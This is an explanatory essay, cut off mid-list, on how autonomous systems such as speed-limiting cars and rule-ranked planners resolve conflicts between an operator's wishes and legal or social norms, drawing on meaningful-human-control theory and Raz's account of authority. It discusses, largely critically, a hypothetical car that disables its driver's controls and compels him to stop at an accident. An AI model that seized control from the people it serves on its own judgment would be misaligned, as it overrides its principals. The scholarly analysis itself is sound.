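# Conflicts between operators' intentions and legal or social norms in autonomous systems: who prevails, who may override, and who answers for it

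## What happens when an operator's wish meets a rule built into the machine?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without moment-to-moment direction from a person. Few such systems work entirely alone. A car keeps its lane while someone sits at the wheel, hospital software checks the prescriptions a doctor types in, and a chatbot drafts the letter its user asks for. The person using or commanding the system at that moment is its operator. Designers also build in rules from other sources, such as statutes, professional standards, social conventions and the manufacturer's own policies. Any such rule is a norm, and a function that upholds it against the operator's wishes is a safeguard. Usually the operator's wishes agree with the norm and nobody notices the safeguard, but problems arise when they conflict.

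A driver who presses the accelerator to reach 70 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit may be impatient, or may have a seriously ill passenger who needs a hospital. The car receives the same signal in both cases unless somebody tells it about the passenger.

### What the car can do

The car's designers can choose among six responses. The car can comply and accelerate to 70. It can warn the driver with a light or a chime but still accelerate. It can resist by making the pedal harder to press, while letting the driver override it by pressing harder. It can block the request and hold 50 however hard the driver presses. It can take over the steering and braking. It can also report the driver to someone else, such as the police or an insurer, alongside any of the other five responses.

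Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares a car's speed with the local limit, taken from a digital map or from road signs. SWOV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2015), a fact sheet from a Dutch road safety institute, sorts these systems by how much control they leave the driver. An informing system displays the limit, and an "open" one also warns the driver who exceeds it. A "half-open" system makes the accelerator resist, but the driver can override it by pressing harder. A "closed" system prevents the driver from exceeding the limit.

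An advisory limit only warns, a soft limit resists but yields to the operator, and a hard limit does not yield. These terms apply to safeguards of any kind. SWOV uses "intervening" for the half-open pedal, whereas the European Commission's *Intelligent speed adaptation (ISA)* page uses that word only for systems that prevent speeding, yet includes cars that let the driver exceed the limit with a "kick-down", a stamp on the pedal. Under the definitions above, such a limit is soft, though it resists strongly. Some systems also change grade during a trip. In a Dutch trial with serious traffic offenders that SWOV describes, one system began by warning and became a speed limiter if the driver kept speeding. Stricter systems generally reduce speeds more but are less popular with drivers.

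A car that takes over from its driver goes further than one that won't exceed 50, which still lets the driver steer, brake and choose the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) imagine such a takeover in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. John, tired and riding home on autopilot, comes to the scene of an accident. He knows he has a duty to stop and help but would rather not. When the car slows down, he grabs the wheel and hits the accelerator. The car disables the wheel and pedals and pulls off the road. A recorded voice tells him to put on his safety vest and go and help, while the car places an emergency call. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that they are not necessarily campaigning for such cars.

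Reporting, by contrast, leaves the choice with the driver but adds consequences. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), one of the 18 interviewed specialists in automated driving wanted vehicles to log incidents such as running a red light, so that the public could hold someone to account.

### Kinds of conflict

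The impatient driver is the simplest case of a conflict between an operator's wish and the law. The speed limit is 50, the car's map shows it correctly, 50 is a sensible speed for that road, and the driver wants to go faster. If any of these facts were different, it would be a different kind of conflict.

Suppose the street is full of children on bicycles and everyone who lives there drives at 25. A driver who asks for 50 breaks no law, only an unwritten norm. Such norms vary from place to place (one interviewee pointed to different habits among Dutch and American cyclists at pedestrian crossings), and they can also contradict the law. Another interviewee thought that an automated car should match the speed of surrounding traffic rather than the posted limit when keeping to the limit would be riskier, but that it should obey the rules at roundabouts even if local drivers routinely ignore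 them. These views are compatible, but a car that acted on both would need some way to tell a safe local habit from a dangerous one.

A manufacturer's policy can be stricter than either law or custom. Calvert, Johnsen and George mention in *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for policymakers and industry, that an update can make a vehicle extra cautious, with a low maximum speed and longer gaps to other traffic. If that update holds the car to 40 on the 50 km/h road, the manufacturer is overriding the driver's lawful request to go 50.

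An operator's wish can also conflict with a law that fits the situation badly. Suryana and colleagues showed experts a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid double yellow line, which forbids overtaking. The opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to. Several experts said the car should cross the line, because a long crawl behind the bicycle would frustrate the drivers behind, unsettle the cyclist and perhaps create other risks. The one expert with a legal background was alone in saying it should stay put. This evidence is limited, because most of the sample worked in universities and the questions asked what the car and others would do. The opinions about what the car should do came only from experts who volunteered them. One British expert also remarked that UK drivers may overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph, which removes the conflict in those cases.

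Calvert and colleagues describe another option for a car that cannot pass a row of double-parked vehicles without crossing a solid line. The car waits until a traffic management centre gives it permission to cross in that one instance.

Finally, the safeguard may rely on wrong data. If the authorities have raised the limit to 70 but the car's map still shows 50, a driver who wants to go 70 is within the law. Such errors were not rare when researchers last tried ISA in the Netherlands. SWOV reports a 2012 estimate that Dutch maps gave the correct limit for 70 to 90 percent of road length. Maps may have improved since. Better data would resolve this kind of conflict, but it would not help the hospital driver.

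In all these cases, the signal from the pedal is the same: the driver wants more speed than the car's settings allow. A hard limit blocks every such request, which is useful when the driver is impatient but a defect in the other cases.

### Meaningful human control

The most developed vocabulary for these conflicts comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments asked that people, not algorithms, stay in control of decisions to use force. They called this "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the phrase a philosophical definition with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and proposes extending it to self-driving cars.

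Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. The idea comes partly from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. For a machine, the test is whether it would have behaved differently had the reasons been different. A hard speed limiter holds a driver rushing to hospital and an impatient driver to the same limit of 50, so it does not track the driver's reasons. It does track the legislator's, because the car would behave differently if the limit changed. Whether the limiter passes depends on whose reasons are relevant, which the definition leaves open. A system can meet the condition by following designers, programmers or lawmakers instead of its operator. On this account, an indiscriminate weapon can meet it even when a commander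 knowingly uses the weapon for an unlawful attack, because it still tracks a human's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated vehicle to comply with all the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but not with a driver's own interpretation of them. How to rank reasons in general is a broader dispute.

The requirement to respond to facts is easier to overlook. An image classifier separated huskies from wolves without a mistake, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. A speed limiter with an old map has the same fault. It gives the right result on most roads, but for a reason that will fail on some.

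The word "reason" is also ambiguous. It can mean whatever moves someone to act, or a consideration that justifies the act. The impatient driver has a reason for speeding only in the first sense, while the hospital driver arguably has one in both. Suryana and colleagues count only justifying reasons, following a distinction in Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022). On that reading, a car can overrule the impatient driver without failing to track any reason.

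Researchers have begun to run the test on actual software. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, showed the cyclist scene to three models of the GPT-4.1 family, which OpenAI had already superseded, and asked whether the car should overtake or stay behind. Some prompts included a policy built from 13 kinds of human reason, such as safety, legality and comfort. The policy moved the models towards overtaking, which most experts had recommended despite the prohibition. The models' sensitivity to particular circumstances was uneven. Their agreement with the experts is partly a result of the method, since the team first picked the model and prompting style that agreed with the experts most often. The results also don't show that a model would notice a relevant reason, such as a passenger in pain, without being prompted.

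Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The condition fails when the two kinds of understanding are split between different people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a carmaker that knows its system's limits and passes all responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions, while the driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the system.

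Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also order reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. The most proximal are intentions such as pressing the pedal, followed by plans such as reaching the hospital quickly, and the most distal are laws and the values behind them. Distal reasons are more remote in time and more complex, and they shape behaviour through nearer ones, as a plan to go home leads to a series of turns and lane changes. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons and governments the distal ones, but one person can hold several that conflict. In a companion story to John's, Lucy is driving manually through fog towards a wreck she cannot see. The car cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck, which overrides her manual control but serves her plan to get home safely.

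Once a system has to track more than one person, conflict of this kind is unavoidable. A car has one speed at a time. If the driver's reasons favour 70 and the legislator's favour 50, every speed disappoints at least one of them, and each further person whose reasons count makes a speed that suits everybody harder to find. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, worked this through in a simulation. A car follows a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal and nothing is coming the other way. A policymaker cares about lane rules, the driver about time, and the cyclist about having enough room and not having a car behind for long. Each person $i$ gives each possible path $T$ a score $F_i(T)$ between 0 and 1, and the total is

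$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i(T)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$ and $B(w)$ is a balance factor, equal to 1 when all weights are equal and to 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

Staying behind the cyclist fully obeyed the law but neglected the other two people, and with equal weights it ranked last of the four paths. The overtake with the smallest gap ranked first, even though the paper describes it as showing limited concern for the cyclist. This can happen because a weighted average lets one person's gain offset another's loss. Other weights produce other winners, and the balance factor cannot decide between them because it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. A designer cannot solve this by leaving someone out, because this approach treats giving a person zero weight as a loss of human control.

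### Who should win, who can win, and who answers for it

Arguments about such cases often mix up three questions. Who should prevail is a moral and political question, and the weights in the formula above are one way to state an answer. The design determines who can prevail. A driver can override a soft limit by pressing harder, but cannot override a hard limit, however good the reason. Who answers for the result depends on who understood the system and what they could have done. The answers to these questions can differ. When a hard limit with an outdated map holds a car to 50 on a road where 70 is legal, the safeguard prevails although the driver should have, and the driver is the person least to blame if the slow car causes a crash.

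*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) points out that in automated driving, control and responsibility may lie with government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver at once. Calvert and colleagues describe a simpler rule that has applied in practice, under which the driver of an automated vehicle is always responsible, but they doubt that it can last once passengers stop watching the road.

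Aviation has faced this problem for longer. Collision avoidance systems can swerve an aircraft out of danger, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. Pilots can still override the system, and airlines have policies on when that is warranted, for instance when the pilot of the other aircraft is clearly overriding theirs. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a pilot whose cockpit does not let him avoid a collision may be responsible if he failed to check the system before relying on it. If he did check it, as far as a pilot can, responsibility may pass back to the engineers and inspectors whose work he had to trust.

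## Which should prevail, the operator's reasons or society's?

Sorting reasons by their distance from an action does not settle which should prevail. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that the substance of human control depends on which reasons do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have proposed one way to use the ordering to decide.

### A veto for distal reasons

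Their procedure has two rules, which one might call the veto and the nearness rule:

1. The veto: act on a reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it.
2. The nearness rule: of the reasons left, act on the most proximal.

Suppose Lucy is driving home through fog and has turned down the autopilot because she distrusts the technology. No more distal reason conflicts with driving by hand, so the car goes where she steers. If a regulation had banned manual driving as unsafe, the veto would have kept her from driving. When the car detects a wreck ahead, her intention to keep straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. The veto removes the intention, the plan becomes the nearest remaining reason, and the car swerves. Lucy then slows down and pulls over to look at the wreck, and the car follows her commands again because nothing conflicts with them.

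John wants to drive past the accident. His intention to accelerate fits his plan to go home, but both conflict with his duty to help, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place further out on the scale. The veto removes both the intention and the plan, leaving only the duty, so the car stops and makes him help.

For the impatient driver on the 50 km/h road, the procedure gives the answer most people would expect. It discards the intention to drive at 70, which conflicts with the speed limit, and keeps the plan to reach the destination, since the car can get there at 50. The driver still steers and chooses the route, but at the legal speed.

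Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a car need not recognise a duty or a plan for its behaviour to reflect one. A "system" in their theory includes people, roads and institutions, so good design can make a car act on reasons it doesn't understand. A speed limiter already works like that. They present the two rules as an example of what an engineer could build. They say their version favours safety and society's rules over individual freedom, and that another could give some proximal reasons priority and users more control. They treat the choice of reasons for any particular system as a moral question, over which sensible people and governments may differ.

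### Where the two rules fail

Ranking reasons by distance gives the same answer for a driver with a seriously ill passenger as for an impatient one. Doing 70 conflicts with the speed limit, and so does the plan to reach the hospital as fast as the road allows. Distance measures how general and remote a reason is, and the speed limit is equally general and remote whether the driver is impatient or trying to save a life.

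A defender of the procedure could reply that values lie beyond laws on the scale, and that a speed limit exists to protect life. If protecting life requires driving at 70, the limit conflicts with a more distal reason and is vetoed. The driver's intention to do 70 stays excluded, however, because a conflict with any more distal reason counts, even if that reason has itself been vetoed. Only the value of protecting life remains, and the car's software would have to calculate what it requires, given how ill the passenger is and who might step off the kerb. Speed limits normally spare drivers that calculation, and requiring the software to make it removes the simplicity that made the procedure attractive.

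Two norms can also lie at the same distance. Suppose John does help, and lifts a bleeding victim into his car. The duty to rescue now favours 70, but the speed limit forbids it. Since neither norm is more distal, neither removes the other, and every speed John could choose conflicts with one of them. The procedure ends in two contradictory instructions. Suryana and colleagues avoid such deadlocks with weighted scores, but somebody must choose the weights.

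The scale also doesn't measure whether a norm is good. If a town barred a minority from its streets after dark, the curfew would be as general and remote as the speed limit, and the veto would enforce it just as firmly, stopping a minority resident's car at the boundary. An outdated map causes a milder version of the same problem, because the car then gives the priority of law to a speed limit that is no longer in force.

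Where a reason falls on the scale also depends on how one describes it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves borrow Donald Davidson's "accordion effect", the observation that one act has many correct explanations, some narrower than others. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to go home and to get an early night before work. John's reason to stop is distal if described as the law of rescue, but about as immediate as a reason can be if described as a person bleeding ten metres ahead. On the second description, his plan to go home would be the more distal reason, and the veto would let him drive on.

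The most serious trouble is that the procedure does not distinguish between preventing an act and compelling one. A prohibition such as a speed limit rules out one kind of action and leaves the driver many others, so the nearness rule still finds something the driver wants. A duty to act leaves almost nothing else to do. In John's case the veto removes everything he wants, and the nearness rule can only select the norm. The rules that cap one driver's speed therefore take the car away from another. A capped driver remains free to choose where to go and whether to go at all. John ends up at the roadside in a safety vest, and a case for capping speed is not yet a case for that. (Whether a machine should make even a forbidden act impossible is a dispute of its own.)

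### Putting the operator first

The opposite policy lets the operator's reasons prevail whenever they conflict with society's. Reversing the scale so that the most proximal reason always won would not achieve this, because Lucy's car would then follow her hands into the wreck, against her own plan. A sensible operator-first policy therefore lets a person's plan veto their momentary intention, but does not let society's reasons, such as the law, veto the plan. That policy saves Lucy, lets John go home and lets both speeding drivers do 70.

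The most radical defence of letting the operator's reasons prevail comes from the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025), Wolff holds that every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on their own moral assessment in each instance. On his view, anyone who obeys a law simply because it is the law fails in that duty, even when what the law commands is right.

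A more persuasive defence comes from *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023), which argues that laws have to be coarse-grained because people could not use or coordinate on a code that covered every circumstance. Even the best state will therefore issue some commands that are wrong in particular cases. A person with no expertise can sometimes recognise the error by knowing something about the case, which Quigley calls "accidental expertise".

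In Quigley's example, a government responds to a pandemic by dividing the country into districts and restricting travel between them. Waivers are slow and hard to get, for good reasons. Someone has a relative a few streets away, in another district, who has an unrelated illness and cannot get proper care. The government has made no mistake, since the boundary had to run somewhere. The person knows less epidemiology than the officials but knows about the relative's situation, which the officials could not have considered, and it seems wrong to insist that the person stay at home. The hospital driver is in much the same position, because whoever set the speed limit knew about the road but not about the passenger.

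But accidental expertise supports only the hospital driver, and an operator-first car obeys the impatient driver too. The added risk falls on other people. A car at 70 carries almost twice the energy of the same car at 50 (the ratio is 70² to 50², or 1.96) and needs almost twice the distance to brake. Quigley notes that general obedience lets everyone act on the assumption that others comply. A pedestrian who steps out at a distance that is safe at 50 relies on that assumption and has no say in the driver's decision.

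One could revise the policy to let operators prevail only where nobody else bears the risk. On a public road somebody else nearly always does, so drivers could still choose their route but would have little freedom over speed. The revised policy might still let John leave, because he did not cause the accident, even though the victims would lose his help.

### What people want and what they have reason to do

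Both orderings treat whatever moves a person as a reason. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control should track normative reasons, the facts that justify an act, rather than motives. A motive is a state of mind, usually a belief joined to a desire, so a person can have one without a normative reason. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motive for taking it but no normative reason. Lucy makes the same kind of mistake when she drives straight on because she believes the road is clear.

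Veluwenkamp's argument starts from theories of moral responsibility, which give the idea of tracking much of its appeal. On the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people control what they do only if they can respond to reasons. An addict with an irresistible craving has motives, since she wants the drug and believes it will give her a high, but she cannot act on her good reasons for stopping. If responding to motives were enough for control, she would have it, and the theory is meant partly to explain why she does not. Veluwenkamp concludes that a theory of control over machines must concern normative reasons too, if it is to be based on theories of this kind.

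Veluwenkamp keeps the proximity scale but wants designers to use normative reasons, meaning good reasons rather than motives, at every distance. The scale should not run from motives at the near end to normative reasons at the far end, because people can be mistaken about their careers as easily as about the next turn. Baum and colleagues also distinguish motives from normative reasons.

This undermines any fixed ranking. In Veluwenkamp's view, intentions, plans, values and norms are, strictly speaking, not reasons at all. The impatient driver's wish to go faster then counts for little or nothing. So does the 50 on the outdated map, because no fact supports it, and the same may be true of the curfew. Among the reasons that remain, distance from the action is a poor guide to weight. A passenger's failing heart, for example, is close to the action and counts for a great deal. Neither "society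 first" nor "operator first" could be right in every case unless weight always rose with distance or always fell.

It may even be a mistake to ask whose reasons should win. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if anyone in the same circumstances would have it, and agent-relative if it depends on who the person is. My reason to visit my mother is agent-relative if it is that she is my mother, but agent-neutral if it is that the visit would produce happiness, in which case visiting a stranger who would enjoy it as much would be just as good. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the operator has no separate set of reasons for society to overrule, because the passenger's illness is as much a reason for the legislator as for the driver, and the pedestrian's safety is as much the driver's reason as the legislator's. Veluwenkamp is mainly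 interested in another consequence, which is that tracking could not then identify who is responsible for harm, leaving that to the tracing condition alone.

This position is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to decide what the real reasons are. Designers who override what drivers want, based on what they think drivers have reason to do, are acting on their own opinion and can be as wrong as Alida. Veluwenkamp gives a standard for judging a ranking but no method for applying it when people disagree.

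### When a rule knows better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when people should let somebody else's judgment about their reasons replace their own. His answer, the service conception of authority, rests on his normal justification thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, one party normally has authority over another if the second would probably act better on the reasons they already have by accepting the first's directives and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

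Speed limits fit Raz's thesis well. The people who set them can consult crash records that a passing driver has never seen. Raz also gives bias and weak resolve as grounds for deferring, and a driver who is late suffers from both. A limit also coordinates drivers, which makes traffic safer because people can predict each other's speed. The thesis counts moral reasons too, so the limit serves the driver's reason not to kill a pedestrian. Raz's account therefore protects third parties without setting society's interests against the driver's.

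Two further theses explain why being late does not excuse speeding. Under the dependence thesis, authorities must base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people concerned. Drivers' interest in arriving promptly is one such reason, and it helps explain why the limit is 50 and not 20. Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons behind it instead of being weighed alongside them, so a driver who weighs being late against the limit counts lateness twice.

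On Raz's account, authority varies by person and subject. His own example is a pharmacologist, who need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe to take but should defer to it about other things. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) describes an independence condition, which also exempts matters where deciding for oneself is better than conforming to the reasons. The choice of friends is such a matter, but speed on a public road hardly is. Raz adds that an authority must be knowable to those under it. Drivers who cannot find out whether the speed limit of 50 shown on the dashboard comes from the law or from an old map are badly placed to rely on it.

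Unjust rules usually fail the test because following them makes people act worse, but there are awkward exceptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he would be worse at it than any other candidate. George best serves his own good reasons by following Nazi orders, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. One reply is that authority can exist only within a minimally just scheme of cooperation, but even the Nazi state may have had schemes like this in some areas, including traffic regulation.

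Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objects that giving good guidance does not give anyone a right to command. Clients who would grow richer by following a financial adviser's instructions do not owe the adviser obedience. Raz answers that a duty to follow need not come with a right to rule. Even so, software that chose better speeds than the driver would not be entitled to impose them for that reason alone.

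### The hospital driver again

Raz's account gives a less definite answer for the driver with the ill passenger. Raz accepts that authorities make mistakes, but he thinks people should usually obey anyway, because if they reopened every case to find the exceptions, they would lose the benefit of having an authority. He allows disobedience when the mistake is so clear that no deliberation is necessary. That may be true when the passenger is unconscious and the road is empty at night, but it is not true when the passenger has chest pains and thinks they are probably indigestion.

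Quigley's main objection to Raz concerns this middle ground, where a command is "suspicious" rather than plainly right or plainly wrong. Some emergencies favour obedience. After a plane crash, passengers with no time to think should do what the flight attendant tells them. A frightened driver may also judge badly, for instance by overestimating how much time speeding saves. Driving at a constant 70 km/h instead of 50 saves less than two minutes over five kilometres, and traffic lights would reduce that further.

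One remedy is for people to discount their own judgment and break the law only when they are, say, 75 percent confident that doing so is right, rather than 51 percent. Raz rejected a similar idea. He reasoned that if the authority is generally more reliable than a person who knows nothing further, that person is still more likely to be wrong than the authority in the cases where they disagree after the discount. Quigley replies that people usually do know something further, and that this knowledge is what makes them confident. The reply works for the hospital driver, who can see the passenger, but not for the impatient driver, who knows nothing about the road that the authorities don't.

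Quigley's own proposal is that people should obey the law out of habit, accept that this will produce some errors, and stop to think when something unusual calls for it. The closest safeguard to this is a soft limit, because exceeding it takes a deliberate act. The resemblance is imperfect, because an impatient driver can press the pedal just as hard as one with a good reason.

Justifying a hard limit on Raz's grounds raises another problem. Kirby observes that people can conform to reason out of fear or through manipulation, without believing that any authority is legitimate. Some of Raz's writings seem to require that belief, because people who follow an authority still rely on their own judgment only if they have judged that it deserves to be followed. Other passages suggest that the belief is unnecessary. If Raz does require it, his theory can explain why the law should prevail over John's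 wishes, since John already knows his duty and lacks only the will, but it does not justify the car that disables his pedals. A state may still be justified in enforcing a rule, but that takes a separate argument.

### The same three cases

The four positions treat Lucy alike, because her own plan settles her case. They differ over the other three.

| | Impatient driver | Driver with ill passenger | John at the accident |
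|---|---|---|---|
| Two-rule procedure | 50 | 50, unless a value beyond the law counts against the limit | The car stops and compels him to help |
| Operator first | 70 | 70 | He drives on |
| Normative reasons | 50 | Whichever speed the facts favour | He ought to stop; whether a car may force him is left open |
| Service conception | 50 | 50, unless the case for 70 is clear | He ought to stop; forcing him needs a further argument |

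Only the operator-first policy lets the impatient driver go 70, which puts the pedestrian at risk. That is a strong reason to reject it as a general rule for roads, though not for choices whose risks fall on the operator alone. In the middle column, the positions that allow exceptions depend on what is wrong with the passenger, which the car cannot learn from the pedal. A car that cannot tell the two drivers apart has to treat them alike, whichever theory of reasons is correct. Its designers must then decide whether it is worse to hold back a driver in a rare emergency or to allow a common offence, unless they give drivers some way to declare an emergency and answer for it later.

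John's case allows more options than the two-rule procedure suggests. In the story, the car takes over the controls and places an emergency call. A car that only warned John and made the call would bring help to the victims while leaving him free to do his duty or not.

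## Can rules of priority be written into a machine?

The two-rule procedure ranks kinds of reason, but software also needs a way to measure how badly each possible action breaks each rule, and an instruction for cases where every action breaks one. Engineers have tried ranking the rules in advance, using software to resolve the parties' competing arguments, and searching a set of rules for conflicts before switching the machine on.

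### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described the ranking method that their company, nuTonomy, used for its self-driving cars. They assume that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. Each rule therefore scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse breaches. No outcome is ruled out, so the car always has a least bad option. If the score for hitting a person is the kinetic energy transferred to the body, a car that can't avoid the collision will still brake.

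The choice of score affects how breaches rank. For a 45 km/h limit, Censi and colleagues consider three scores: 1 for any speeding at all, the number of seconds spent above the limit, and that time multiplied by the largest excess. The first score treats a minute at 50 km/h and five seconds at 90 km/h alike. The second gives them 60 and 5, and the third gives them 300 and 225, so both count the five seconds at 90 km/h as the lesser breach.

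A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule $r$ on which $x$ does worse, some higher-ranked rule $r'$ favours $x$:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y) \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If every rule has its own rank, outcomes are compared like words in alphabetical order. The top rule decides unless the outcomes tie on it, in which case the next rule decides, and so on. A lower rule can't make up for a worse result on a higher one. The order may also be partial, leaving some pairs of rules unranked. Some outcomes then cannot be compared, and developers add priorities until the car's behaviour is settled.

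In the simplest example, a car can't stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane, so the car crosses. If crossing would mean hitting an oncoming car, Censi and colleagues suggest giving priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over avoiding those that others cause. The car would then stay in its lane and hit the obstacle. This ranking follows legal fault, so it may not minimize harm.

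### The car behind the cyclist

The same method can handle the car stuck behind a cyclist. Suppose the solid centre line runs for another 500 metres, the speed limit is 50 km/h, the cyclist is doing 15 km/h, the opposite lane is empty and the passenger is impatient. Staying behind the cyclist takes 84 seconds longer than driving at the limit. Passing at 50 km/h puts the car over the line for about four seconds.

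| Rule | Score | Stay behind | Cross and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | energy transferred | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | metres short of 1.5 m from the cyclist | 0 | 0 |
| Centre line | seconds across it | 0 | 4 |
| Delay | seconds lost | 84 | 0 |

If the rules are ranked in the order of the table, the manoeuvres tie on collision and clearance, and the car stays behind because passing would break the centre-line rule. If the delay rule ranks above the centre-line rule, the car passes. If nobody has ranked those two rules against each other, the manoeuvres are not comparable and the rulebook permits either.

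In a third manoeuvre, the car squeezes past inside its lane and leaves the cyclist 0.8 metres. This scores 0.7 on clearance and zero on everything else. A designer worried about the law might rank collision first, then the centre line, then delay, then clearance. The car would then squeeze past, which is the most dangerous of the three manoeuvres for the cyclist. Censi and colleagues show the same effect with an obstacle in the road, where swapping the ranks of lane-keeping and clearance changes which path the car takes.

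The table leaves out the passenger's impatience because it doesn't change the 84-second delay. A designer could add a "hurry" button that swaps the last two rules, but that would let passengers set aside the law. A rule for medical emergencies, ranked above the centre-line rule, would be easier to defend.

Strict ranking is also crude. If avoiding delay ranks above obeying the solid line, saving a single second is enough to justify crossing. The designer could count only delay beyond two minutes. The car would then stay behind on 500 metres of solid line but pass on a kilometre of it, where the delay is 168 seconds. The outcome now depends as much on the two-minute threshold as on the ranking, and no legislature chose that threshold.

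Under the British exception for slow cyclists, the line score for passing would be zero, so passing would be the best manoeuvre under either of the first two orders.

### Orders that bend

Strict ranking is slow to compute because the software must solve a separate optimisation problem for each level of priority, many times a second. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and handle them all in a single optimisation problem. They square each breach and multiply it by a weight that falls steeply from one tier to the next.

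If the centre line has a weight of 1,000 and delay a weight of 1, for example, the penalty is 1,000 × 4² = 16,000 for crossing and 84² = 7,056 for staying behind, so the car stays behind. On the kilometre of solid line, the penalty for staying behind is 168² = 28,224, so the car crosses. A large enough gain in a low tier can thus outweigh a breach in a higher one. Hajieghrary and colleagues state this and describe their ranking as a bias with no guarantee that it will hold, so even collision avoidance can give way in principle.

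The planner, built at the lorry-automation company Torc Robotics, typically needed 28 milliseconds per decision. The team ran it in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenes. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers', but its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points lower than theirs. It also logs how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer can check afterwards.

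However, it plans only three seconds ahead, which is too short to cover an 84-second delay. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with a related problem. A car that starts to overtake a long truck may be obeying every rule at that moment, yet be unable to finish or pull back in before it reaches a traffic sign that changes what is allowed. By the time the breach falls within the car's planning horizon, the car can no longer avoid it.

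Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, offer a larger test bed, with 19 driving rules and priorities that can change with the context. Their rankings agreed well with human judgments of driving. They also found that how a rule is scored can matter as much as its priority. If clearance is scored by its worst moment, the car avoids any very close pass. If it is scored by the sum of all shortfalls, the car may accept one very close pass to avoid many slightly tight ones.

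### One speed limit, 52 programs

Programmers can implement even a speed limit very differently, though it ought to be the easiest traffic rule to program because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would issue speeding tickets from the data. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

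The programmers had to decide questions that a speed sign leaves open, such as whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or hundreds, and whether to excuse brief speeding. The experiment was about enforcing the limit, but anyone who programs a car to obey it faces similar choices.

Vaguer rules leave more decisions to the programmer. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns the British Highway Code's advice on following distance into a formula. It multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If the factor is 1.5 for fog and 2 for a wet road, a base of 40 metres becomes 80. Multiplying the base by both factors would give 120. The Code's general advice to leave room to stop doesn't specify which method to use.

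### Jiminy: settling it by argument

A rulebook contains a single ranking of rules, whereas *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) starts from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law, each with its own norms. Its software represents each stakeholder by a list of norms that the stakeholder supplied in advance.

The software chains norms into arguments that lead from the facts to an obligation. Some arguments defeat others, and an argument is acceptable only if every argument that defeats it is rejected. A set of arguments that can be accepted together forms a position. There is a dilemma when the remaining positions contain contradictory obligations.

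In the main example, a smart speaker sold in Norway picks up signs of an event that could cost many lives. The law requires the device to be lawful and the company to follow the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. The user wants privacy protected but also wants grave threats reported. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects such a threat. Jiminy then goes through up to four steps:

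1. It works out each stakeholder's position separately. The law's is to comply, the user's is to protect privacy and the manufacturer's is to collect data, so they clash.
2. It puts all the arguments together. Two positions survive, one for collecting data and reporting the threat, the other for protecting privacy.
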